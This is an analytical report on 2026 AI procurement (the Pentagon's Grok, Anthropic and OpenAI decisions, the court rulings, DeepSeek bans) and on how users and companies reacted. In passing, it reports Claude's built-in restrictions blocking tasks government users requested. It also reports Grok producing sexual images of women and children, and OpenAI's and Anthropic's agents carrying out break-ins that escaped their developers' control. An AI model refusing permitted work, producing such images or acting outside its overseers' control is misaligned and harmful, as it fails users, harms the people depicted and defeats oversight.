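In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) describes several assessments of Grok from before and after the contracts were awarded. Most public information about these assessments comes from people the newspaper did not name.

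| Reported assessment | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|
| In November 2024 the National Security Agency (NSA) found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with other models, including Claude | Unnamed sources |
| Under President Biden, the Pentagon's AI office declined to use Grok because of weak safeguards, poorly documented training data and too little testing by xAI | Unnamed sources |
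| The Pentagon's responsible AI team questioned whether Grok met government standards, and its head resigned partly because safety had become an afterthought | Unnamed sources; he did not confirm this when asked |
| A team at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, found a "broader tendency toward unsafe compliance" | A quoted report; unnamed sources on who received it |
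| The GSA reviewed Grok rigorously and followed its usual procedures | A named GSA official |
| Grok did not match its competitors on all the abilities the military needs | Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI strategist |

The accounts are consistent with each other and with xAI's poor marks on several scorecards. But officials who had lost an argument about Grok had a reason to talk to reporters. The NSA did its review before xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, so some of the findings may have been out of date by 2026. The GSA's report was about "unguarded configurations", so Grok might have done better with extra filters.

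Weak safeguards can also be useful to a military buyer. According to the Journal's sources, officials found Grok good at imitating an adversary in war games, which a more cautious model might refuse to do.

The Pentagon approved Grok for classified use in February 2026, after xAI agreed to let the military use it for all lawful purposes. Sean Parnell, the department's spokesman, called xAI one of America's "national champion" AI companies. According to unnamed sources, however, the GSA kept Grok off USAi, a site where federal employees can try different models, largely because of safety concerns. Officials had instructions to put xAI's logo on the site, so for a while USAi displayed the logo without offering the model.

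### Why the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

Anthropic had passed the government's checks, according to the undisputed facts listed in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and approved Claude for sensitive unclassified work. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

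In autumn 2025 the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limit on weapons by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for tasks in which a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that lawmakers did not foresee, so a promise to obey existing law would not protect Americans. Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would betray its founding purpose.

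Hegseth's main reason was that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Claude is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

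On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label, which he made official on 3 March. Under Secretary Emil Michael had set out the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during combat, that it had demanded a role in approving operations, and that it had used the press against the department. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The evidence for some of these claims is weak. Michael later explained that the "approval role" referred to Anthropic's offer to consider exceptions to its limits on request. Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

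The day after Hegseth formally excluded Anthropic, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and said they were "very close". The government also conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque, so the department probably did not exclude Anthropic because it had found Claude less secure than competing models.

Officials may still have considered safety as they understood it. People in defence often use the word to mean dependable performance, and if these officials did, Anthropic's limits counted against the company.

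### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's expulsion. The day before, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that the company was exploring classified work with the same safeguards as Anthropic, according to The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI later said that its contract allowed all lawful purposes but ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. It said it would enforce these limits partly by running the models in the cloud under its own safety controls.

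Amodei called this arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo, which *The Information* published and the government later cited in court. He thought the government disfavoured Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had backed AI regulation and had kept to its limits. As competitors, Amodei and Altman each had an interest in making his own company look principled.

Whether OpenAI's limits are as strict as Anthropic's matters for predicting what the Pentagon will buy. If they are, the Pentagon was willing to accept such limits and dropped Anthropic for another reason, perhaps the company's politics or its public criticism. If OpenAI's limits only restate existing law, the simpler explanation holds, that the Pentagon keeps suppliers that accept its term and drops those that refuse. Outsiders would need to see both companies' full contracts to tell which is true.

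### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington, D.C., because Hegseth had relied on two laws. It won in California in August and lost in Washington in September. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the laws define a supply chain risk differently.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
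|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Label and government-wide ban unlawful | Exclusion from Defense Department work lawful |

The judges also differed on how much control Anthropic has over Claude. Judge Rita Lin in California relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and that the department and outside cloud providers test each new version first. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) was more worried about what Anthropic could train into the next version. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote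 that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage". *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that built-in restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing tasks government users requested. Lin discusses one such case, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem.

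Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington, arguing that Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage and had not intended it for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that motives were irrelevant under this law.

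The exclusion remains in force. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but other agencies may buy it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018.

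MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief from 17 former officials who fear that the ruling will discourage developers from adopting safeguards. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total revenue for 2026 by billions of dollars. Anthropic was seeking an injunction when it gave this estimate, which leaves out any gains from consumers who admired its refusal. Even so, few developers would risk such losses for limits they did not take seriously, so the refusal is better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than most of its published policies.

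The government was still interested in Anthropic's models after expelling the company. In April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its model with strong cyber abilities. According to news reports that Lin cites, the NSA and NASA were starting to use it. Agencies that had dropped Claude on political orders were apparently ready to return to Anthropic for a capability they wanted.

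### Approved models that few agencies use

A federal contract allows agencies to use a model, but they may still prefer another one. Civilian agencies have to publish inventories of their AI uses every year, and in May 2026 Reuters used these to show how little the agencies used Grok. Price is unlikely to be the reason, since Grok cost only 42 cents per agency.

Safety may be one reason Grok has few government users. The GSA reportedly kept it off USAi, the site where employees try out AI, because of safety concerns, and the NSA's review reportedly deterred parts of the Pentagon from using it. But a model missing from that site will have few users even if no employee has thought about its safety. Low use could therefore reflect the safety judgment of a handful of reviewers rather than that of the employees.

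Performance could explain the same figures. Analysts told The Wall Street Journal that the military had preferred Claude because many in the industry considered it more reliable. An official who rejects Grok for making mistakes could truthfully give either performance or safety as the reason.

Agencies probably also favoured suppliers they already used. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and many civilian offices already bought software from Microsoft or Google. xAI's government-wide contract began only in September 2025. Security approvals take time, and staff who have built a working process around one model have little reason to rebuild it around another.

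The inventories would be more informative if they recorded which models each agency considered and why it rejected the others. Without that information, researchers could compare the tasks for which agencies use Grok. If safety is the obstacle, agencies would probably use Grok for low-risk work, such as summarising public documents, but not for decisions about benefits. If performance is the obstacle, they would probably avoid it for both. If habit is the obstacle, Grok would probably have a larger share of new projects than of old ones.

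Even a careful comparison would leave out much of the government. Hickok points out that the 2,133 uses of AI that agencies had reported by early 2025 did not include military or intelligence work, and that later inventories were late and incomplete. The inventories contain little information about GenAI.mil, which offers Grok and is available to more than 3 million military and civilian personnel.

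### Buying at home and banning DeepSeek

In January 2026 France's defence ministry announced an agreement that gives all its services access to models from Mistral, a French developer, on French infrastructure. Its stated aim was sovereignty, meaning that France should control its own data and not depend on foreign companies for important technology. Mistral was near the bottom of the Transparency Index at the time and came last in the AI Safety Index six months later.

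The French ministry and the Pentagon gave different grounds for their decisions, but both wanted a supplier that would not refuse them. Michael feared that Anthropic would withhold Claude during an operation. A French official who relies on an American model has to consider that the developer, or its government, might do the same. To avoid this, the Pentagon sought a contract term, while France relied on the supplier's ownership and location.

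Governments that banned DeepSeek were mostly worried about data security. DeepSeek stores users' data in China, according to its privacy policy, and Chinese law can require companies to help the intelligence services. Taiwan told government agencies not to use DeepSeek at the end of January 2025, and Australia banned it from government devices a few days later. Several South Korean ministries blocked it in February, and the Czech Republic barred it from public administration in July. They all acted before the US government published its comparison of DeepSeek's safeguards with those of American models, so that evidence cannot have influenced their decisions.

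Governments' concerns about data are hard to separate from their concerns about a developer's nationality. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said his government's approach did not depend on a product's country of origin. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott banned DeepSeek from state devices together with Chinese social media and share-trading apps, which suggests that nationality mattered more than anything specific to AI. One test is whether a government lets its agencies run DeepSeek's open models on their own computers, which they can do without sending data to China. A government should allow this if it is worried only about data, but not if it distrusts Chinese developers.

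### Which criterion would have predicted each decision

The table compares the decisions with the safety evidence that existed at the time or soon afterwards.

| Decision | Did safety evidence point the same way? | Criterion that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Biden-era Pentagon declines Grok | Yes, according to unnamed sources | Safety and security review |
| Pentagon gives contracts to four developers | Not for xAI | Capability and American ownership |
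| GSA keeps Grok off USAi | Yes, according to unnamed sources | Safety review |
| Pentagon approves Grok for classified use | No | Acceptance of "all lawful uses" |
| Pentagon excludes Anthropic | No | Refusal of that term, or public criticism |
| Pentagon signs with OpenAI | Partly, as OpenAI had the second-best grade | Acceptance of the term, unless its limits match Anthropic's |
| Civilian agencies drop Claude | No | The president's order |
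| France chooses Mistral | No | French ownership and control of data |
| Governments ban DeepSeek | Yes, but they gave other reasons | Data stored in China, and nationality |

Safety reviews seem to have mattered most when specialists had the authority to decide and their superiors had not yet taken a position. Once Hegseth and Trump had intervened, their instructions predicted agencies' choices better than the reviews did. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes State Department staff who were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP", and it found no record that any agency had documented a supply chain concern about the company before then. M-26-04 predicts none of these decisions, partly because it exempts national security systems and was issued after most of the contracts.

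A single dispute cannot show why Anthropic was excluded, because Anthropic refused the term, criticised the government in public and was out of favour with the president at the same time. No other developer refused the term quietly or accepted it while criticising the policy. The two courts examined much the same events but disagreed about which of these factors had motivated the Pentagon.

The case is also a poor guide to what other governments, or even a later American one, would do. The Pentagon worked with Anthropic's limits for about two years before objecting to them, and it had turned down Grok under the previous president. A city that needs a chatbot for parking permits has little reason to ask about autonomous weapons. It is more likely to care about price, accuracy and residents' privacy, and to buy whatever its existing software company offers.

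## What users did when developers' conduct became news

On 27 February 2026 the US government expelled Anthropic for refusing to drop two limits on the military use of Claude, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. This was close to a *natural experiment*, because many people learned something new about the two developers' conduct over a single weekend, while ChatGPT and Claude themselves hardly changed. If users care about conduct, some should have switched from one chatbot to the other.

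Some clearly did. It is harder to establish how many moved, whether they stayed and whether safety was their reason.

### One weekend in percentages

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) is the source of the most repeated figure, a 295 per cent rise in US uninstalls of ChatGPT's app on Saturday 28 February compared with the day before. The average daily change over the previous 30 days was 9 per cent. Claude's US downloads rose 37 per cent on Friday and another 51 per cent on Saturday, doubling in two days, and Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store. Lee works for Sensor Tower, which sells estimates of app use.

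A rise of 295 per cent means uninstalls almost quadrupled, but Lee does not give the number they started from, so the percentage does not show what share of users deleted the app. If 100 million Americans have the app and 20,000 delete it on a normal day, the rise adds 59,000 deletions, or 0.06 per cent of users. If 200,000 normally delete it, the rise adds 590,000, or 0.6 per cent.

The 9 per cent average is a poor comparison too. If uninstalls had grown by 9 per cent every day, they would have risen thirteenfold in 30 days. The average must instead combine large rises and falls. For example, a 50 per cent rise followed by a one-third fall leaves uninstalls where they began, but the two changes average to an 8 per cent rise. Lee also compares levels, which is more useful. From 28 February to 3 March, daily uninstalls averaged three times their level in the previous 30 days.

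The other figures for ChatGPT in the United States also depend on the baseline.

| Measure | Change on Saturday | Another comparison |
|---|---|---|
| App downloads | −13% | About 1% below Thursday, because they had risen 14% on Friday |
| Daily users of the app | −13% | 2% below Monday 23 February |
| Website visits | −16% | On Sunday, 17% below Monday 23 February |

The app had only slightly fewer daily users than on the Monday before, which suggests that most people kept using it. Website visits fell further, but they would probably have been lower on a Sunday than on a Monday anyway, because many people use ChatGPT for work or study.

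Estimates for the same weekend differ. Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026) reports that Appfigures, a competitor of Sensor Tower, put Claude's growth in US downloads on Saturday at 88 per cent, compared with Sensor Tower's 51, and estimated that Claude overtook ChatGPT that day. Lee reports that it did so on Monday. First place in the App Store reflects how many people are installing an app, not how many already use it, and ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's.

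### Counting the boycott

A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions and kept a public tally. The tally rose quickly, but what it counted changed over time.

| When | Number claimed | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Pentagon deal | 17,000 | Pledges from people who had cancelled or would cancel |
| 2 March | 1.5 million | People who had "taken action", including by sharing boycott messages |
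| Later that week | 2.5 million | Cancellations, pledges and social media shares |
| Later in 2026 | 4 million | An estimate based partly on signatures and share counts |

TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* gives the first figure, and Farrant (2026), *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, gives the second. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* and Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* give the others. The later totals could include people who shared a post but never had a ChatGPT account, and the campaign wants the number to look large.

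Even if all 2.5 million had been users who left, they would have made up less than 0.3 per cent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. In *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, Alberto imagines a loss of 10 million users, 500,000 of them paying about $20 a month. That would cost OpenAI $120 million a year, or 0.4 per cent of its 2026 revenue target of roughly $30 billion. A company could easily accept such a loss in exchange for a large government customer.

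### Whether the change lasted

Attention lasted beyond the first weekend. According to *State of AI 2026*, another Sensor Tower publication (Huang, 2026), US uninstalls of ChatGPT peaked in the week of 9–15 March, at about three times their average. New downloads returned to normal sooner. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March, after which ChatGPT led every day until the report came out in June, though by much less than before. ChatGPT's app reached one billion monthly users worldwide in May.

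Surveys that recruit people at random provide a check on the app data, because they include people who use a chatbot on a computer. Epoch AI, a research organisation, and the pollster Ipsos asked American adults which AI services they had used in the past week. Epoch AI reports these figures for Claude:

| Interviews | Share using Claude weekly | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3–5 March | 3.0% | 2.4–3.6% |
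| 13–15 March | 4.4% | 3.7–5.2% |
| 3–5 April | 4.3% | 3.4–5.4% |

The first interval falls just short of overlapping the second, and it overlaps the third. Claude was the only service with a statistically significant upward trend, and that trend would not have been significant if Epoch AI had corrected for testing ten services at once. Each wave included only about 50 to 90 Claude users. The results therefore suggest a real increase in early March that lasted at least a month, but they don't establish its precise size.

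They also can't measure the whole effect of the dispute, because the first interviews took place several days after Claude's downloads jumped, and some of the new users may already be in the 3.0 per cent. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) doesn't provide a comparable earlier figure. It surveyed adults in the week before the dispute came to a head and found that 6 per cent used Claude, but it asked whether they *ever* used it. Comparing that with Epoch's 3.0 per cent would wrongly suggest that Claude lost half its users when its downloads were rising.

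The polling firm Edison Research at SSRS does have a proper baseline. It interviewed about 1,000 randomly recruited adults on 5–9 February and again on 14–18 May (SSRS, *AI Usage in America*, 2026). The last two columns of this table derive from the results in PPC Land (2026).

| Assistant | Had heard of it, Feb → May | Used it in the past week, Feb → May | Users per 100 who had heard of it, Feb | May |
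|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 88% → 90% | 36% → 43% | 41 | 48 |
| Gemini | 80% → 85% | 25% → 38% | 31 | 45 |
| Copilot | 64% → 69% | 14% → 17% | 22 | 25 |
| Claude | 21% → 42% | 4% → 9% | 19 | 21 |
| Grok | 42% → 50% | 7% → 6% | 17 | 12 |
| DeepSeek | 25% → 34% | 1% → 4% | 4 | 12 |

Weekly use of Claude roughly doubled. The increase is too large to be sampling error, and given the sample sizes, the true rise was probably between 2.5 and 7.5 percentage points. But ChatGPT, the target of the boycott, gained 7 points in the same three months, or about 19 million adults. Gemini gained 13 points, although Google had not refused anything. Growth in the whole market more than made up for any users OpenAI lost to the boycott.

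Later measurements cover AI in general more than Claude. Epoch AI and Ipsos interviewed another 2,015 adults on 9–11 October. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) calls this the first wave of a monthly tracker and warns that new wording may affect comparisons with March. The tracker should give researchers a better baseline for future scandals than they had for this one. Many people who tried Claude seem to have kept another assistant for most of their work, as Zou's survey in June suggested.

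### Other reasons to try Claude

Claude was already growing quickly when the dispute came to a head. On 8 February Anthropic ran its first Super Bowl advertisement, which mocked ChatGPT for putting advertisements in its answers. Appfigures' *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off* estimates that Claude's daily downloads rose from about 63,000 in mid-January to 225,000 on 17 February. Downloads of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all fell slightly or moderately between mid-January and the week of the game, so Claude's rise was not part of a general increase. Comparing March with January would therefore overstate the effect of the Pentagon dispute, because some of the growth came before it.

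Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, writes that Claude ranked 42nd in the App Store before the advertisements and had stayed in the top ten since, but Lee puts it more than 20 places below the top on 22 February. If Quiroz-Gutierrez is right, the refusal moved Claude up by a few places at most, and the advertising accounted for the rest of its rise.

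Advertising and news coverage can both win users just by making a name known. In the Edison table, the share of Americans who had heard of Claude doubled, and so did the share who used it, so in both months about one in five of those who knew the name were users. One would expect this if publicity made more people aware of Claude without making it more attractive to those who already knew it. However, people who first hear of a chatbot from the news are probably less keen on AI than those who found it earlier. If so, the ratio would have fallen unless something attracted these newcomers, and the refusal could have done so.

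More than half of the gain in awareness may predate the final weekend. PPC Land reports that awareness of Claude rose by 58 per cent between early and mid-February. That would be a rise from 21 per cent to about 33 per cent, or 12 of the 21 points it gained by May. Edison attributed the rise partly to the Super Bowl and partly to the quarrel with the Defense Department, which some people had evidently heard about before the government expelled Anthropic. Anthropic also continued to advertise, and according to Huang, its US advertising spending in the first quarter was almost 13 times its level a year earlier.

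Product quality could also explain some of the growth, especially the part that lasted. PYMNTS's *Employees Say Claude Is the AI They Can’t Work Without* reports that Claude's users are more likely than those of any other major assistant to call AI essential or productive at work. Epoch AI and Ipsos found that 80 per cent of Claude's weekly users in America live in households earning more than $100,000, compared with 64 per cent for Copilot, the next highest (The Decoder's *Survey finds Claude's weekly active users in the US skew far wealthier*). Well-paid professionals may want a tool that helps with office work or programming, but they may also be more likely to follow a dispute about government contracts, so the income figure doesn't show whether the product or the dispute attracted them.

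ChatGPT had been losing market share well before anyone organised a boycott. Fortune (2026) reports that its share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1 to 45.3 per cent in the year to January 2026, while Gemini's rose from 14.7 to 25.2 per cent. ChatGPT's share would probably have fallen further in March even without the boycott.

Party politics is the hardest influence to separate from the dispute itself. TechRadar reports that activists started QuitGPT after learning that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a political group supporting Donald Trump. The campaign was not originally about weapons or surveillance. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that some users who abandoned ChatGPT after the Pentagon deal also cited the donations. Trump had meanwhile called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company",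 which could have made it more appealing to some of his opponents.

Claude also became the most popular free iPhone app in six other countries, including Germany and Canada. American party loyalty can't be the direct cause there, though dislike of Trump could be. A panel that recorded Americans' party, their chatbot use before February and what they had heard about the dispute could separate these motives better. If it showed that Republicans who knew about the refusal also moved to Claude, politics would be a much weaker explanation.

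### A refusal and a safety record

Despite these other explanations, the refusal itself may still have won users, as the timing suggests. Claude's US downloads doubled in two days, nearly three weeks after the Super Bowl, while Gemini's rose by only 9 per cent. Limits on military use are also part of what people mean by safety, so a person who installed Claude because Anthropic would not allow its use in autonomous weapons was choosing on a safety criterion in that sense.

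Experts' safety grades cannot explain the sudden change in users' behaviour. Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores in the AI Safety Index hardly changed between December 2025 and July 2026, while weekly use of Claude doubled. A small minority of users may still have had the scores in mind when choosing a developer.

That same week, on 24 February, Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, which bears directly on catastrophic risk. Three days later its downloads were climbing steeply. If users had been weighing Anthropic's whole safety record, the loss of the pledge should have offset some of the appeal of its refusal to the Pentagon. Perhaps it did, and the increase would otherwise have been larger. More likely, few of the new users had heard of the pledge. The refusal can be explained in one sentence, but understanding why the pledge mattered requires knowing what the safeguards were and when they would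 have applied.

Users also seem to have paid little attention to how the two companies' terms compared. Axios describes the limits in OpenAI's agreement as similar to Anthropic's, and outsiders could not inspect both contracts that weekend. They could see that Anthropic had lost a customer over its limits and OpenAI had gained one. That was evidence that Anthropic was sincere, but not that Claude was less likely than ChatGPT to help someone make a pathogen.

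### Grok's images and the summer's break-ins

Other scandals concerned safety more directly, but users reacted to them much less or even in the opposite direction. At the turn of the year, for example, people used xAI's Grok to make sexual images of women and children. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) cites figures from Apptopia, another seller of app data, showing that Grok's share of the US market rose from 14 per cent in December to 17.8 per cent in January. During 2025 its share had grown by about 1.1 points a month, less than a third of January's rise.

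Bad publicity may have helped Grok. VKTR reports that downloads surged just as the news broke that Grok would undress people in photographs on request. Some of those who installed it presumably wanted to do that, and others may have been curious. Edison's surveys suggest that the publicity brought few lasting users. Between February and May, the share of Americans who had heard of Grok rose from 42 to 50 per cent, but the share who used it weekly went from 7 to 6 per cent, a change well within sampling error. Both surveys came after the scandal began, so they can't show whether it drove anyone away.

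Grok's images mostly harmed the people in the photographs, not Grok's users. In the lemons model, customers keep buying an unsafe product when the harm falls mostly on other people. Grok's case goes beyond the model because the lack of safeguards attracted some customers.

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in the summer of 2026 came closest to what the experts worry about, because the developers had lost control of their own systems. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September, a third more than the 900 million it had in early March. Most of that growth may have come before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, so the figures don't show how users reacted to the news.

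Monthly data are a little more informative. Apptopia, which asks whether there is a backlash against AI chatbots, found that chatbot apps other than Copilot declined by 3.4 per cent in August. This was their third monthly fall in a row and left them 13.9 per cent below their May peak. The decline started in June, before the break-ins were disclosed, which suggests that the break-ins were not the main cause. The figures also imply an average fall of about 5.6 per cent a month in June and July, so the decline slowed in August, the first full month after the disclosure. School and university holidays could account for much of the pattern. Because the figure combines all these apps, it would not show users moving from ChatGPT to another app in the group.

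Survey data, by contrast, show AI use rising. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of American adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8 per cent in March to 19 per cent in August. Surveys count AI use at work and in web browsers, which app data miss. Neither source shows people giving up AI because developers had lost control of their agents.

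Users had less reason to switch in the summer than in February. ChatGPT worked as before, and the immediate victims were other companies. Users also had no obviously safer alternative, because Anthropic, which had attracted people in February, had disclosed break-ins of its own. The theory predicted that news of misconduct would influence users most when they could easily check it and had a comparable product to switch to. The Pentagon dispute met both conditions, since anyone could see who had refused and Claude was a close substitute. A person worried about escaped agents in August would have had almost no evidence for judging whether Google's were any better controlled.

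### The reasons users give

Users' own explanations are consistent with this, though researchers have seldom asked them about safety. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed people in late 2025 about the assistants they used. For each assistant, respondents rated the importance of nine reasons for adopting it from 1 to 5: value for money, answer quality, ability to handle images and other media, interface, speed, suitability for work, recommendations, discounts and content policy. The table gives the leading reasons for four assistants.

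| Assistant | Main reasons (average importance) | People rating it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Interface (4.06), speed (3.86), suitability for work (3.83) | 139 |
| Claude | Suitability for work (3.84), answer quality (3.80), recommendations (3.71) | 45 |
| DeepSeek | Recommendations (4.02) | 41 |
| Grok | Content policy (3.69) | 26 |

The survey's nine items did not include a developer's safety record, so it cannot show that people ignored it. The closest item was content policy, which mostly counted in favour of weaker safeguards. Awan and colleagues think Grok attracted people who found other assistants too restrictive, which would help explain why news of its weak limits did not put them off. Of the answers to open questions about what frustrated people about AI models, 22 per cent concerned made-up information and 15 per cent censorship. Made-up information is a safety problem if safety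 includes reliable answers, while the censorship complaints were about too much caution.

The sample is small and unusual. Awan and colleagues recruited mainly through Reddit groups on AI and technology, and received 388 responses, of which 237 supplied the comparisons between assistants. About 80 per cent of respondents with complete data used AI daily, and 28 per cent were software developers. These respondents probably know more about AI companies than most users, but depend more on how well the tools work. They answered before the Pentagon dispute, so some might name different reasons now.

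Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) finds that the public worries most about misinformation, job losses and data privacy, and much less about threats to civilisation. It finds that Gemini was the only leading AI brand to gain notable trust in the United States over the year. Gemini's weekly use also grew more than any other assistant's in Edison's surveys. Google made no prominent safety decision that would explain either increase. People may have come to trust Gemini by using it, and many got it with their phones, since Sensor Tower credits much of its growth to Google's Android system.

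Judging by the boycott figures, users appear more likely to leave over price than over a developer's conduct. Awan and colleagues asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25 per cent, or $5 a month on a $20 plan. A fifth said they would switch to a competitor, and another 14.5 per cent said they would stop using AI tools. The sample is small, and people exaggerate in answering such questions. But if only a tenth of those who said they would leave did so, 3.5 per cent would still go, more than ten times the share of ChatGPT's users that QuitGPT's 2.5 million represents.

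Switching is also a weak commitment, because many people use more than one assistant. In the same survey, 82 per cent of active users had used at least two assistants in the previous six months, and more than half had used three or more. Alberto puts the share of chatbot users with more than one app installed at only one in five, up from one in twenty at the end of 2023. Somebody could therefore install Claude to reward Anthropic's refusal and keep using ChatGPT. Edison's figures suggest that many did, since weekly use of both assistants rose that spring.

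## What companies say they look for and what they buy

Companies should be better than individual users at choosing AI developers based on safety. Many employ security staff who can understand technical evidence. Companies can also question a developer before they sign a contract, and they could lose a lot if it mishandles their data. Executives say safety matters to them, but they seem mostly to mean protecting their own companies' data, and nearly all the leading developers can satisfy a buyer who asks about that.

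### The reasons executives give

In 2024 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 600 IT decision-makers about their companies' use of AI, according to a summary on Hugging Face (2024). Willison (2024) quotes its findings on why companies switch language models: 46 per cent cited security and safety, 44 price, 42 performance and 41 expanded capabilities. The figures add up to 173 per cent, so many respondents gave more than one reason. Even if all 600 answered, each figure would have a margin of error of about 4 points, so the lead of security and safety over price could easily be chance.

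Menlo gives more weight to performance when it explains which developers gained customers. Anthropic's share of the business market rose from 12 to 24 per cent that year, and Menlo attributed part of the gain to companies leaving GPT-4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when Claude became the best model available. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which presents itself as the safety-conscious developer, so Menlo benefits if buyers believe that safety is a common reason to switch.

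The phrase "security and safety" also covers several worries. When Menlo asked why AI projects had failed, companies attributed 21 per cent of the failures to data privacy problems and 15 per cent to made-up answers. They had experienced both problems, but not a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, has asked large companies about their criteria every year since. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability. One executive explained that most models now did most tasks well enough, so price mattered more. A criterion can therefore rise in the ranking because buyers have stopped worrying about another.

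Concern about data security can also lead companies to buy opposite kinds of model, so that concern alone doesn't predict which kind they will choose. In 2024, a16z found executives planning to use more open models, which a company can run on its own computers, largely because they wanted control over their data. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reported that by January 2026 more than a third of large companies preferred closed models, and that data security was one of their reasons. That August, Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reported renewed interest in open models, partly because they give companies more assurance that nobody is training a competing product on their data.

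### What a security questionnaire asks

Large companies usually send a software supplier a questionnaire before they buy. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a widely used one, the Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire. It has more than 250 yes-or-no questions in 17 areas, including encryption, data centres, staff and incident handling. The alliance wrote it for cloud services in general, so it has no question about whether a product could help someone make a pathogen.

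Buyers of AI add questions about training data and legal liability. The table lists some typical questions and shows whether the answers could help a buyer choose between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Question | Do the answers separate the three? |
|---|---|
| Has an outside auditor checked your security controls? | No. All three have the usual reports and certificates (SOC 2 and ISO 27001) |
| Do you encrypt our data and limit which staff can see it? | Hardly. Business software suppliers do this as standard |
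| Will you train models on our data? | No. By default, all three leave business customers' data out of training |
| Will you protect us if someone sues over a model's output? | Slightly. All three offer some cover against copyright claims, with different exceptions |
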